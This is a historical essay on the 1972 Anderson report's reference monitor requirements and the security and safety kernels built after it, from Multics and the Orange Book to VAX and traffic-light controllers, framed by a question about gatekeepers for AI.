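# The reference monitor requirements of 1972 and the gatekeepers of guaranteed-safe AI

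## The reference monitor in the 1972 Anderson report

In computer security, a reference monitor checks a program's every attempt to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. A 1972 report to the US Air Force set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking: it must be tamperproof, it must run every time, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Since 2023, AI safety researchers have proposed a gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI system or its output act only if a safety specification demonstrably holds relative to a world model. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and the world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. Can a gatekeeper meet the three requirements, and can anything that depends on a world model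 be small enough to analyse and test completely?

### A machine shared with a hostile programmer

The requirements come from a panel of ten specialists that the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division engaged in February 1972. The panel's members came from universities, computer firms and the National Security Agency. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out their view of the problem and a research plan to solve it. The report carries the name of the panel's deputy chairman, the consultant James P. Anderson.

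Staff officers from ten Air Force commands described to the panel the computers they had and the ones they wanted. They wanted large machines that many people could use at once from terminals, including people with Top Secret clearance and people with none. Often very little of the work was classified. Two commands, one for logistics and one for airlift, estimated that less than one percent of the data in their planned systems would be. No available machine could keep classified data from users who lacked clearance for it, so the Air Force bought separate computers, ran classified jobs at night with the terminals disconnected, or cleared every user to the highest classification level on the machine. The panel estimated that these arrangements cost about $100 million a year.

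Guards, locks and encrypted lines already gave fair protection against outsiders. The unsolved threat was what Anderson called the malicious user, a person authorized to use the machine who tries to defeat its controls from within. This user was dangerous because someone who can write and run programs can use the computer itself to attack it. A user who can only send queries to a database is limited to what the query system offers.

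In the second volume, Anderson traced the weakness of ordinary operating systems to the way most machines of the time protected memory. The hardware had two states. In the user state, it confined a program to its own region of memory. In the supervisor state, which the operating system used, it applied no such limit, because the operating system had to reach all of memory to do its job. But the operating system also ran most of its services for users, such as reading a file, in the supervisor state. An operating system then had more than 100,000 instructions, and nearly all of them could access all of memory, so a mistake almost anywhere in it could give a user control of the whole machine.

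The panel thought it would be futile for this purpose for the Air Force to repair the mistakes or add a layer of security on top. Manufacturers had designed their systems for a benign setting in which violations were accidents. They had added controls here and there with no model of what the controls were jointly meant to achieve, so nobody could say where one was missing. Anderson gave the example of one large system whose user and manufacturer made over 250 changes to its operating system after a successful break-in exercise. The changes took 10 to 15 man-years of effort over six months. In a second exercise, breaking into the repaired system took less than one man-week.

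The panel was just as doubtful that break-in exercises could show a system was safe. "Tiger teams", groups of specialists who attack a system to test it, had succeeded in every case the panel knew of. If one had failed, the result would have depended on the team's skill, and a large system might still have held a route that the team had missed. A successful attack proves that a system is insecure, but Anderson argued that an unsuccessful one leaves its security unknown. The panel wanted a design that someone could positively demonstrate to be secure, which meant first deciding what the design had to guarantee.

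### The access matrix and the reference monitor

Parts of the concept predated the report. In 1969 Clark Weissman, later a member of the panel, described a time-sharing system for the IBM 360 in *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*. One design aim was to build the security mechanism as an isolated part of the system, so that people could check it for correctness and completeness. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) gave abstract models that covered most existing ways of controlling access. The panel said it derived its own concept from work by Butler Lampson, G. S. Graham and Peter Denning. In a 1976 introduction reproduced in UC Davis' *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula likewise credited Lampson with the abstract formulation of access control, and the Anderson panel with the reference monitor.

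In this formulation, a subject is anything that can use the system's resources, such as a user or a running program. An object is anything a subject can use, such as a file, a program, a printer or a stretch of memory. Subjects are objects as well, since one program may have the right to stop another. An access matrix has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell holds the rights of that subject over that object.

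A hypothetical machine has two users and four objects. Its weather file is unclassified and its target list is Secret. The computer centre's staff wrote its report program, which prints tables from any file the user names.

| Subject | Weather file | Target list | Report program | Printer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst, cleared for Secret | read, write | read | execute | write |
| Contractor, no clearance | read | no rights | execute | write |

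M(s, o) is the set of rights in the cell at the row of subject s and the column of object o. The monitor lets s exercise right r over o exactly when r is in M(s, o). If the contractor's program tries to read the weather file, the monitor allows it because M(contractor, weather file) contains "read". The monitor denies the program's requests to write to the same file, because "write" is not in that cell, and all its requests involving the target list, because the cell for that list is empty.

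Now the contractor runs the report program, as the matrix allows, and names the target list as the file to print. The report program, rather than the contractor's own program, tries to read the list. The panel required each reference to be checked against the authority of the user for whom the program is running, so the monitor checks the contractor's row and refuses access. The panel separately and explicitly required the same check for operating system services. If the centre had exempted the report program because its own staff wrote it, the contractor would have obtained the target list.

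The matrix also permits a leak that the monitor cannot prevent. The analyst's program may read the target list and write to the weather file, so it can copy the list into the file, where the contractor may read it. The matrix permits every reference along the way, so the monitor allows the leak even when it works correctly. Lampson (1990), in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, described the rules that military systems adopted against this: a subject may read only from objects at its own level of secrecy or below, and may write only to objects at its own level or above. Under those rules, an analyst working at the Secret level loses the right to write to the weather file. A reference monitor only enforces the rights listed in its matrix, so someone else must ensure that the matrix reflects what its owners want.

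Four terms follow from this and are easy to confuse. The *reference monitor* is the abstract idea that every reference by any program to data, programs or devices is checked against a list of authorised references. The *reference validation mechanism* is the combination of hardware and software that implements this idea on a given machine. The *security kernel* is the software part of the reference monitor and access controls, gathered in one place and separated from the rest of the operating system. The *trusted base* is wider than any of these. Lampson's glossary calls it the "trusted computing base" and defines it as the components that must work for the system to meet its security specifications.

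Anderson saw no limit to the situations the idea could cover, and thought it did not matter whether the objects in a matrix were files or programs. Lampson's 1990 examples of objects include a bank account and a naval gun, for which the operation to permit or refuse is "fire three rounds".

### The three requirements

An access matrix needs a mechanism to enforce it, and the panel set three conditions for that mechanism. In Anderson's words, the reference validation mechanism "must be tamper proof", it "must always be invoked", and it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness "can be assured".

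The panel thought the reason for the first requirement was obvious, since the mechanism's decisions are worthless if a user can alter it. The second volume mentions alteration by hand as well as by program. The mechanism also has to protect the record of who may do what, because a user who could write "read" into an empty cell would not need to attack the check itself. Anderson therefore expected the security kernel to contain the programs that maintain the authorisations. The tools used to build the kernel also mattered, because a hostile programmer could leave a trap door, a hidden way round the controls, in the software that translates the kernel into machine code.

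The second requirement, which later writers call complete mediation, allows for exceptions, but Anderson's reason for it shows what they entail. A designer may have to suspend the check for some group of programs. Those programs then become part of the security apparatus and must meet the first and third requirements themselves, so nobody may be able to tamper with them and they must be small enough to analyse completely. In the invented machine, excusing the report program from the check would have made a routine for printing tables part of the security apparatus. Each exemption adds to the code that has to be right, and a designer who grants many of them will sooner or later have too much code to analyse completely.

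The third requirement is the easiest to misread, because "small" suggests a limit on the number of lines and Anderson set none. Since the mechanism provides the security, there is no basis for certifying anything unless someone can establish that the mechanism works correctly in all cases and that the system always invokes it. The second volume words the condition in two other ways. It says the mechanism must be small enough to test, "exhaustively if necessary", and it equates being small enough with being "capable of being proved to be correct". In all three wordings, the mechanism must be small so that it can be examined completely. A long program with a complete proof would therefore qualify, while a short one would fail if nobody could fully check its behaviour.

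The permissible size of a reference monitor depends on the verification methods available, which were weak in 1972. To prove a program correct, one writes down formally what it must do, turns the specification and the code into a single mathematical statement, and proves that statement from assumptions about the programming language and the machine. Anderson reported that nobody had yet done this for a program of more than a few hundred lines, and that even a minimal security system would need at least ten to a hundred times as much. The panel did not know how to meet its own requirement. It recommended measures that fell well short of a full proof: structured programming (building a program level by level, with an argument for the correctness of each), proofs for the security features, and thorough testing of the whole, until the people responsible for certification were satisfied.

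Certification would require first proving that the abstract model of the system was secure, including that no program could bypass the modelled mechanism, and then demonstrating that the actual system corresponded to the model. The demonstration would have to be repeated after every update. The panel hoped that most of the operating system would not need certifying. If every security function were in one kernel that no other program could alter, a mistake elsewhere could crash the machine or garble a printout but could not disclose a secret. The panel presented this as a hypothesis and acknowledged that it could only surmise how much code was crucial to protection until someone tried to design a kernel.

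### GCOS III measured against the requirements

The panel applied its requirements to a system the Air Force knew well, Honeywell's HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. At first sight, the machine seemed to have a kind of reference monitor. A hardware bounds register held the limits of the running program's memory, and the hardware blocked any direct attempt by the program to reach outside them.

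A program that needed to read or write a file had to call the operating system, GCOS III. While serving that call, the operating system was, as Anderson put it, in effect an extension of the user. But most of GCOS III ran in the supervisor state, where the hardware suspended the bounds check. The check therefore applied to the user's own program but not to the far more powerful program acting on the user's behalf. This broke the rule that the mechanism must always be invoked.

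If all of GCOS III counted as the reference validation mechanism, no part of the system would be exempt from it. That would meet the second requirement, that the mechanism always be invoked, but not the third, that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. GCOS III and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, and the panel argued that nobody could be sure of having fully analysed or tested that much code. The panel also thought the record of successful break-ins was enough to show that the system failed the first requirement, that the mechanism be tamperproof.

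The appendices to the second volume give more evidence for that last point. Anderson described an attack on a GCOS III installation whose operators had seen the danger and tried to limit what people at terminals could do. They had withdrawn assembly language and removed file operations and subroutines from FORTRAN. But the attackers found an oversight in the FORTRAN compiler that let them run their own instructions. They then asked the file system for a user who did not exist. To look up the name, GCOS III read part of its master catalogue, which held users' names and passwords, into the requesting program's memory. It then returned an error message but left the catalogue data in that memory.

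The attackers' program read only its own memory, which the bounds register correctly permitted. GCOS III made the forbidden reference when it accessed the catalogue on their behalf with the check switched off. Anderson found the same pattern across the successful attacks the panel had reviewed, in which either the attacker's program or the operating system working for it made a reference that the user had no authority to make.

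The catalogue attack is strictly a theft of information and does not show tampering. Another flaw in GCOS III comes closer to tampering. The system did not fully check the addresses that users supplied, so a user could make it move the record of a time-sharing user's state to any place within the time-sharing subsystem, overwriting whatever was there. The panel considered all other commercially available systems open to similar criticism.

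The panel saw two ways forward, one of which was to limit what the subjects could do. It thought a secure query system feasible even on Honeywell hardware of this family, provided that users had access to nothing else. Anderson wanted the query language to refer to data only by name, never by storage location, to offer only the functions that the application needed, and to have no link to an ordinary programming language. The system would interpret each query itself and never give the user a machine-language program to modify, which would partly meet the first two requirements. A trap door in the underlying software would remain a risk.

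The other approach still allowed general programming but changed the machine. On some computers, including the Honeywell 6180 with its Multics operating system, the hardware checked every reference to code or data against a descriptor, a small record of where the item was and what the program could do with it. Operating system services could then run with the descriptors of the user who had called them, so they no longer needed access to all memory. Only the functions that created and managed descriptors and kept the list of authorisations would need to be privileged. The panel proposed spending about $8 million over six years on a prototype, preferably on Multics, and several groups later built kernels.

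### What the concept leaves out

The panel stated explicitly that a reference monitor addresses one threat, the malicious user of a machine that supports general programming, and that it relies on three other protections. The first is authentication, the positive identification of every user at all times. If the contractor has learned the analyst's password, the monitor will check the contractor's request against the analyst's row and release the target list, even though the matrix and the check are both correct. The second is physical protection of the computer, its terminals and its tapes and disks, since anyone who steals a disk can read it on another machine. The third is protection of the lines between users and the computer. Anderson left these three outside the concept because existing techniques could supply them.

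The fourth assumption was that the hardware works, or tolerates its own faults. The panel admitted that existing techniques could not guarantee this and relied instead on experience that hardware failures had rarely affected security on large shared machines. The evidence was thin. The second volume cites limited experience with a few time-shared systems, and notes that virtually no machine of the period had circuits to check that its memory protection was operating. Under Lampson's later definition, all of this hardware belongs to the trusted base, so even a perfect security kernel would have been only part of what the Air Force had to trust.

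## Building security kernels, 1973 to 1991

The Air Force soon held Multics, the panel's preferred base for a prototype, to the same three requirements. In *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), Paul Karger and Roger Schell described their attempts to break into the system on two generations of Honeywell hardware. They concluded that Multics was not certifiably secure and that the Air Force should not open it to users without clearance. But they judged its design much better than that of other systems of the time. They considered it adequate for a machine that held Top Secret data if all users had at least Secret clearance, and a suitable base for a certifiably secure system.

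Schell, the Air Force major who had commissioned the Anderson panel, pursued both ideas. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recounts that Schell persuaded the Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon to buy a Multics system for this limited use. He also assembled the funding for Project Guardian, which was to rebuild the core of Multics as a security kernel. Some senior Air Force executives believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and headquarters never fully supported the project. It ended in 1976, early in the design phase.

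### The first kernels and the model behind them

The MITRE Corporation, an Air Force research contractor, got further with a demonstration kernel for a much smaller machine, the PDP-11/45 minicomputer. The kernel had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, according to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997). Anderson had put the limit of program proving at a few hundred lines, so a kernel of this size was not far beyond that limit.

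Larger projects followed, several funded by ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Stephen Walker, who ran ARPA's computer security work, described their common design in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*. The kernel runs directly on the hardware and makes every decision about access. A larger program called an emulator runs above the kernel and provides the services of a familiar operating system such as Unix, so existing programs can run unchanged. As the panel had hoped, a mistake in the emulator cannot give a user access that the kernel would refuse.

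The kernel's minimum size depended partly on the hardware. On the PDP-11, disks and other devices had direct access to memory, so the routines that operated them had to be inside the kernel. Honeywell designed an optional module for its Level 6 minicomputer that controlled the devices' access to memory in the same way as any other access, so the device routines could stay outside the kernel.

To prove a kernel secure, its builders also needed a mathematical definition of security. Most took it from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE. Their model turned the military rules against reading upwards and writing downwards into conditions on the state of the system. The condition on writing, which they called the *-property (pronounced "star property"), forbids a subject from reading one object while it can write to another at a lower level. They proved their Basic Security Theorem by induction.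 It states that if the system starts in a secure state and every change of state respects the conditions, then every state it can reach is secure.

In principle, the theorem meant that evaluators only had to check that the kernel followed the model, rather than imagine every possible attack. Schell told an Air Force audience in 1979 that such a kernel would withstand even attacks its designers had never thought of.

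That promise depended on the definition. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z" that responds to any request by lowering every subject and object to the lowest level. Only one level then remains, so nobody can read upwards or write downwards, but everyone can read everything. McLean claimed that the theorem still holds for this system. Whether System Z refutes the model is disputed, and MacKenzie and Pottinger leave the question open. At the least, it shows that a proof that a system conforms to a model is only as good as the model.

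### Programs that must break the rule

The *-property turned out to be too strict for ordinary work. Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) gives the example of a print spooler, a program that queues users' documents until the printer is free.

The spooler has to print documents at every level, so it runs at the highest, say Top Secret. If the queued files were also Top Secret, a user with a lower clearance could not look at them, even to find out whether a job had finished. Designers therefore give each queued file the level of its owner. The spooler can still read all the files, because the rules allow a subject to read objects at lower levels. But it also has to delete each file after printing it, and the *-property forbids a Top Secret subject from altering an Unclassified object, which includes deleting it. Unless someone relaxes the rule, printed files pile up in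 the queue.

The usual solution was to make the spooler a *trusted process*, a program that the kernel exempts from the rule. The kernel's code need not grow, but a spooler that may write downwards could also copy Top Secret text into an Unclassified file. Somebody has to verify that it never does, and that no hostile program can take over its privilege. The trusted base therefore consists of both the kernel and the spooler. Anderson had warned that any exempted program would become part of the security apparatus.

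Other programs besides spoolers were also exceptions. KSOS, a kernel-based version of Unix that Ford Aerospace built for the Defense Department, had trusted programs for backing up and restoring files and for parts of its network interface. A program that restores a whole file system has the same conflict as the spooler, because it handles the most secret files and must also write files at every lower level.

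Some systems were built to break the rule. The ACCAT Guard passed messages between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one. Messages could go up freely, but a human Security Watch Officer had to approve each one coming down. The Guard's builders used the KSOS kernel, which permitted only upward flow, so they had to write trusted processes to bypass this restriction for everything sent down. Verifying these processes took far more resources than planned, and Rushby could not see what the kernel had contributed to the Guard's security.

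Bell and LaPadula included trusted processes in the final version of their model but gave no method for establishing when a process deserved trust. Without one, nobody knew what to prove about a trusted process such as a spooler, or how to combine that proof with the proof of the kernel. Rushby concluded that there was no real justification for calling such systems verified.

### Covert channels

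Rushby also criticized some kernels, such as the one that the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built for Unix, for protecting only the physical representation of information. They could stop a program from reading a file, but they could not stop a program with legitimate access from signalling the file's contents to someone else indirectly, through a *covert channel*.

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a covert channel that needs only an ordinary file lock. A Top Secret program and an uncleared program can both read the same unclassified file, and the uncleared program can also write to it. To prevent confusion, the operating system refuses writes to a file while another program is reading it. The Top Secret program reads the file to send a one and leaves it alone to send a zero. The uncleared program keeps trying to write and notes when the system refuses. The secret gets out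 one bit at a time, even though the access rules allow every reference that succeeds.

Other channels use timing. A Top Secret program can occupy the processor until a chosen moment, and a less privileged program can read the clock as soon as it gets its turn.

A kernel can leak in the same way through its own records. *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 1984) illustrates this with an office in which clerks with different clearances fetch folders from vaults. A filing clerk in the Unclassified vault keeps a directory of its 26 folders, all of different sizes. A Secret clerk, who may fetch Unclassified material, asks for the fifth smallest folder, then the 14th, ninth, seventh, 13th and first. As positions in the alphabet, these numbers spell "ENIGMA". The filing clerk can write the word down and hand it to the next Unclassified visitor. Any component that serves several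 security levels and records requests therefore has to be trustworthy, even if it handles nothing secret.

Designers could close some of these channels by giving each level its own share of a resource, but this often slowed the machine badly. Walker held that a kernel could eliminate unauthorised direct access completely, but that some indirect channels would always remain, since even switching the power off can convey a message. One prospective user decided to tolerate leaks at about the speed of a teletype but not at the speed of a line printer. The builders of a kernel for IBM's System/370 likewise settled for reducing the channels to "acceptable bandwidths". Engineers thus replaced an absolute rule with a permitted rate of leakage for covert channels. Complete mediation covered every reference to the objects in the access matrix, but information could also travel through locks, clocks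 and queues outside it.

### The separation kernel

Rushby blamed these troubles on making one central mechanism impose one policy on every part of a system, rather than on poor design of particular kernels. The requirements for a secure spooler, for example, depend as much on its function as a spooler as on the policy of the system around it.

Rushby asked readers to imagine that every user had a separate computer, with separate wires to a shared file server and a shared printer server. The file server would run a single program, which an evaluator would verify against the military rules. The printer server would have its own requirements, such as printing the right classification on each job's header page and never mixing two jobs. The users' machines would need no verification, because they could reach one another only through the servers.

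A device that encrypts network traffic shows how little software may need checking. Its red component receives readable data from a host computer, and its black component sends packets out to the network. Data passes from red to black through an encryption unit. The two components must also exchange unencrypted packet headers, so a second line bypasses the unit. The red software is too large to verify and could send secrets over the bypass. The designer puts a small program, called the censor, on that line to check that the traffic looks like legitimate headers. Security depends on no other software, although the censor can only reduce the leak to an acceptable rate.

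Separate boxes were often too expensive, so Rushby proposed a kernel that would simulate them on one processor. A *separation kernel* keeps the components apart and lets them communicate only through specified channels. It enforces no policy about secrecy levels. To verify it, an evaluator proves that each component behaves as if it had a machine to itself, which Rushby called proof of separability. This proof is independent of the proofs about what individual components do, such as those for the censor or the printer server.

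Rushby expected sceptics to object that the components still interact. For instance, the printer server needs a special service from the file server to delete printed files at all levels. He answered that conventional kernels contain the same interactions in a less visible form. That is a fair answer, but although the separation kernel can be small and simple, the trusted base still includes the file server, the printer server and every other component with a security task. Rushby's design divides verification into parts that people can understand one at a time.

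### The Orange Book

The US government meanwhile turned the three requirements into a standard. In 1983 a new computer security centre at the National Security Agency published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which became known as the Orange Book. Companies would build products at their own expense, and the centre would assign each product to a class. The classes, from weakest to strongest, were D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1.

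Class B1 introduced security labels and the military rules for reading and writing, and class B2 added a formal model of the policy. From class B3 upwards, the trusted base had to contain a mechanism that met the three requirements of 1972. The Orange Book set no limit on the size of the trusted base, but a passage that Rushby quotes required developers to direct "significant system engineering" toward minimizing its complexity and to exclude any module that was "not protection-critical". They also had to argue convincingly that the specification of the trusted base agreed with the security model.

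Class A1 added mathematical proof of the design. Developers had to use an approved verification tool to show that the specification agreed with the security model, but they did not have to prove that the program agreed with the specification. Early plans had gone further. In 1979 Grace Nibaldi of MITRE proposed one level that required proof of the source code and a higher one that extended the analysis to the machine code. Drafts of the Orange Book still contained a class A2 for verified source code. Lipner notes that the published version reduced it to a speculative section on what might lie "beyond A1".

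Practical experience with code proofs explains the retreat. One of the few finished proofs was for the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines. An estimate based on that project was that a highly trained specialist could produce two to six verified lines a day, and that there were fewer than 200 such specialists.

Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, called the result a "travesty of mathematical proof". They argued that a verified design is no reason to trust a program until someone has shown that the program implements it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended the choice, saying that proofs about code are worthless if the specification is wrong, and that by the time an evaluation ends, the vendor is three or four versions further on. That is a good reason to start with design proof. But Anderson had demanded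 assurance that the mechanism itself works correctly, and by that standard Boyer and Moore were right that class A1 left out a necessary step.

Rushby found fault with the official definitions as well. In his office example, a guard in the hallway decides which vault each clerk may enter, acting as the reference validation mechanism. The guard may work perfectly and still be useless if the offices have connecting doors, because an Unclassified clerk can walk into the Secret office and copy what is there. Only the third requirement, which Rushby summed up as correctness, is a property of the guard. The other two, that nobody can tamper with the guard and that everyone has to pass him, depend on the building. The first job of a trusted base is therefore to provide an environment in which a reference validation mechanism can work.

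If a system's connections let each program reach only the resources it is permitted to use, the system might not need to check access while it runs. Rushby regarded this as another way to implement the reference monitor, in which the designer makes the access decisions when laying out the system. For more complicated resources, he preferred a separate check on each one, suited to what that resource does.

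### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), one of the largest computer makers of the time, aimed for class A1 with its VAX machines. It conceived the project in 1981, had a research prototype running by 1984 and began full trials with outside users in late 1989. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) describes the product as a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual machine ran its own copy of an ordinary DEC operating system, VMS or ULTRIX-32. The kernel treated a whole virtual machine as a subject and controlled its access to disks and other devices. It did not need to interpret the files inside the virtual machine, so DEC could leave VMS and ULTRIX-32 out of the trusted base.

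The kernel contained almost 50,000 executable statements. The team never completed its formal specification, which would have exceeded 12,000 lines. The developers admitted that they had never achieved "ideal coupling" between the formal work and the coding. Even with a complete specification, they would have relied on informal argument and testing to show that the code matched it, because class A1 did not require code proof. They were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, but DEC cancelled the project before an evaluation could confirm it.

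DEC applied the requirement that the kernel be tamperproof to the kernel's development too, since a hostile colleague could have planted a trap door. It kept the development computer off the company's network and in a locked cage, inside a locked laboratory that only the kernel group could enter. Such precautions are practical only when few people work on the critical code, which is another advantage of a small kernel.

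The virtual machines shared a processor and disks, so the team could not remove every timing channel. Instead, it used a technique called fuzzy time, in which the kernel added random variation to the times a virtual machine could observe, so that two virtual machines could signal to each other only slowly. Karger and four colleagues reported in a 1991 retrospective that the kernel performed well enough for them to do much of its development in virtual machines running on it.

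DEC never sold the kernel. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, who said that cancelling the project made better business sense than shipping an unprofitable product. By 1990 the VAX models it ran on were slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, and prospective users complained. Export controls would have hindered sales even to close NATO allies. The product was also a time-sharing system, and customers had largely moved to workstations. But some of Lipner's colleagues thought there were enough buyers.

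### Why the third requirement was the hardest

Engineers had workable ways to meet the first two requirements, at least for direct access to data. The hardware kept other programs out of the kernel's memory, and the kernel checked every attempt by a program to access a file. Engineers had much more trouble making the trusted base small enough to verify completely. The table gives the sizes that MacKenzie and Pottinger report for three systems.

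| System | Size of the critical software | How far proof got |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted Packet Interface | over 4,000 lines | code proof completed |
| SCOMP, Honeywell's kernel-based minicomputer | about 10,000 lines in the kernel and 10,000 in trusted software outside it | design proof, A1 rating in 1985 |
| VAX security kernel | almost 50,000 statements | formal specification never completed |

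Trusted processes added to the work of verifying SCOMP. Half of the software that had to be right was outside the kernel, and the verifiers had to do much tedious analysis by hand because their tools could not fully process a complex specification. Code proof was out of the question for the VAX kernel because, at two to six lines a day, its 50,000 statements would have taken one specialist roughly 30 to 100 years. A team at UCLA attempted code proof on its much simpler Unix kernel but stopped after 35 to 40 percent.

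The requirements also conflicted with one another, since every exception to complete mediation enlarged the trusted base. Yet a system that allowed no exceptions could be almost unusable. Lipner cites a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with military email in which this happened to a system based on the Bell and LaPadula model.

Poor sales make it harder to say how much of the failure was technical. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems, and its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most five percent over B3. But slow verification contributed to the poor sales because products were out of date by the time they passed. Lipner lists 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products. Only five were at class B3 and four at A1.

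Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military data network, received one of the A1 ratings in 1991. Its developers had trained the programmers in the formal notation and made the mathematicians review the code, but the evaluation still took five years. Blacker was also an awkward fit for the standard. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* points out that the standard's classes were explicitly for standalone computers. Blacker's developers often could not tell which parts of a network to count as subjects and which as objects.

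European governments thought part of the difficulty was that the Orange Book tied strong proof to elaborate security functions, so a simple device could not get a high rating however thoroughly it had been verified. The European criteria graded proof and functions separately, which let a simple system get a high rating for formal proof.

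## What a monitor can enforce: from secrecy to safety, 1986 to 2005

Engineers built the security kernels of the 1970s and 1980s to keep secrets. In *Kernels for Safety?*, first presented at a symposium in Glasgow in 1986, Rushby (1989) asked whether the same design could also stop a computer from causing physical harm. The answer was a qualified yes. A kernel can rigorously guarantee that certain *faults of commission*, in which a system does something it should not, will not occur. Faults of omission are those in which a system fails to do something it should.

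### What a kernel can guarantee

Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, restated Rushby's guarantee as a formula. Let P be a condition that must always hold, such as "the lights for two crossing roads are never both green". Let op be the set of all operations that programs on the machine can perform, inside or outside the kernel, and let op* be the set of all sequences of those operations. The kernel enforces P if

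P(α) is true for every α in op*.

The formula covers every order in which programs might perform operations, whether the programs contain honest mistakes or were written by an attacker. The proof therefore does not depend on the quality of the software outside the kernel.

For the formula to hold, the kernel must control every variable that P mentions, and nothing outside the kernel may be able to make P false. The first condition is a severe restriction when the aim is to prevent physical harm. A kernel in a nuclear plant controls commands to the equipment but not the temperature of the core, so it cannot guarantee that the core never overheats. An engineer has to use a rule about signals instead. In Ammann's example, the software must issue a shutdown command within a fixed interval after a sensor passes its threshold. A proof about the kernel does not cover how the plant behaves, so it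 cannot show that this rule is enough to protect the core.

In *Critical System Properties*, Rushby (1993) explained why the guarantee is limited to faults of commission. A kernel influences the programs above it only by withholding facilities from them. Suppose programs can open two valves only by calling the kernel, and the kernel refuses to open one while the other is open. No program can then have both open at once. But if the plant needs one valve open and no program asks for it, the kernel has no request to refuse and the valve stays shut.

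A kernel can also enforce an order of events, such as "ready, aim, fire". It can block firing until the aiming program has run, but it cannot ensure that the program has aimed correctly. Rushby considered the objection that a kernel might bring about a desired behaviour by offering only one way to do something, but he regarded this as a side effect of denying all the other ways.

Omissions mattered less when the aim was secrecy, because few secrets leak from an idle computer. With machinery, doing nothing can be dangerous. Engineers can sometimes make inaction safe, and Rushby took an example from the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson. A program checks measurements from a nuclear reactor and marks those out of range as "tripped". Certain combinations of tripped measurements shut the reactor down. The obvious program starts with every measurement untripped and marks the bad ones as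 it finds them. If it stalls halfway, the reactor may keep running when it should stop. A safer program starts with every measurement tripped and clears each one only after finding it in range. If this program stalls and a timer interrupts it, the unchecked measurements stay tripped, and the worst outcome is an unnecessary shutdown.

In the safer design, the reactor needs approval to keep running, and a kernel can withhold that approval. This works only if the machine has a safe state to fall back on. Rushby's standard example of a system without one is flight control, because an aircraft in the air has no safe alternative to normal service.

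### Safety kernels for a surgical device and a traffic light

Wika and Knight (1994) developed the idea of a safety kernel in *A Safety Kernel Architecture* while working at the University of Virginia on software for an experimental neurosurgical device. Developers usually wrote safety-critical software afresh for each product, which was expensive, so Wika and Knight looked for classes of safety rule that many devices could share. A developer would supply the parameters for a particular device, and a translator program would generate the kernel from them. They expected the kernel to run alongside a large amount of unreliable software. They chose rules for the kernel by considering how critical each rule was and whether enforcing it there would make both the kernel and the application simpler and easier to verify.

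A year later, Wika's *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* drew on two case studies, the surgical device and the university's nuclear reactor. Wika concluded that a kernel could enforce a significant set of rules directly related to operating a device, even when certain components failed. The application still had to operate the device. Wika also showed that several methods of analysing and testing the kernel were feasible, which is encouraging but falls short of the complete analysis that Anderson had required.

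Ammann, at George Mason University, worked through a smaller example in full. Everyone knows the rules of a traffic light, but the software is complicated because it has to deal with road sensors, network messages, commands from a front panel and emergency vehicles. The source code of a controller could exceed 10 megabytes. Ammann put a kernel between this software and the lights. The kernel records the colour of the light for each direction, the time of its last change, the controller's mode and any error. Other programs can change a light only by calling one of the kernel's operations. Ammann took the safety rules from an industry standard and had the kernel enforce four of them:

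- Whenever the controller is in normal operation or automatic flashing mode, at least one of any two conflicting directions has a red light.
- A light may change from red only when every conflicting direction has been red for its clearance time, which a traffic engineer sets at up to 25.5 seconds.
- In normal operation, a light may change from yellow only after a set time of 3 to 25.5 seconds.
- After an error, the controller must stay in its start-up flashing mode for a minimum time, which the engineer sets between 6 and 16 seconds.

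To prove that no sequence of calls can break a rule, Ammann looked for the operations that could affect it. Only the operation that turns a light red can affect the rule about yellow lights. Before it acts, it checks how long the light has been yellow. Programs outside the kernel cannot alter its records, so they cannot bypass this check.

Ammann also considered what the kernel would do with a faulty controller program that Leveson and two colleagues had analysed. At one point the program switches the north-south light directly from green to red and turns the east-west light green. The kernel would block the change to red because the north-south light had not turned yellow first.

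The application still decides which light to change and when. Ammann's draft also required a minimum green time, but the final version dropped this from the kernel. A short green is not dangerous in itself, and an emergency vehicle may need one. The kernel also never turns a light green unless the application requests it, so if the requests stop, one road may face a red light indefinitely. Ammann noted that an interruption of service is itself a safety concern, but this kernel cannot prevent one.

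Traffic lights already had a separate hardware monitor that checked the controller's outputs and forced the lights into a safe flashing state if it detected a fault. The monitor and the kernel catch different faults. If an engineer has set a yellow time of four seconds and a red clearance of two, the kernel would refuse a delay of five seconds because it is shorter than the six-second total. The hardware monitor would accept it because it enforces only a general minimum of 2.6 seconds. But if a short circuit lights two green lamps at once, the kernel's records still look correct. Only the hardware monitor detects the conflict, because it checks the signals that reach the lamps.

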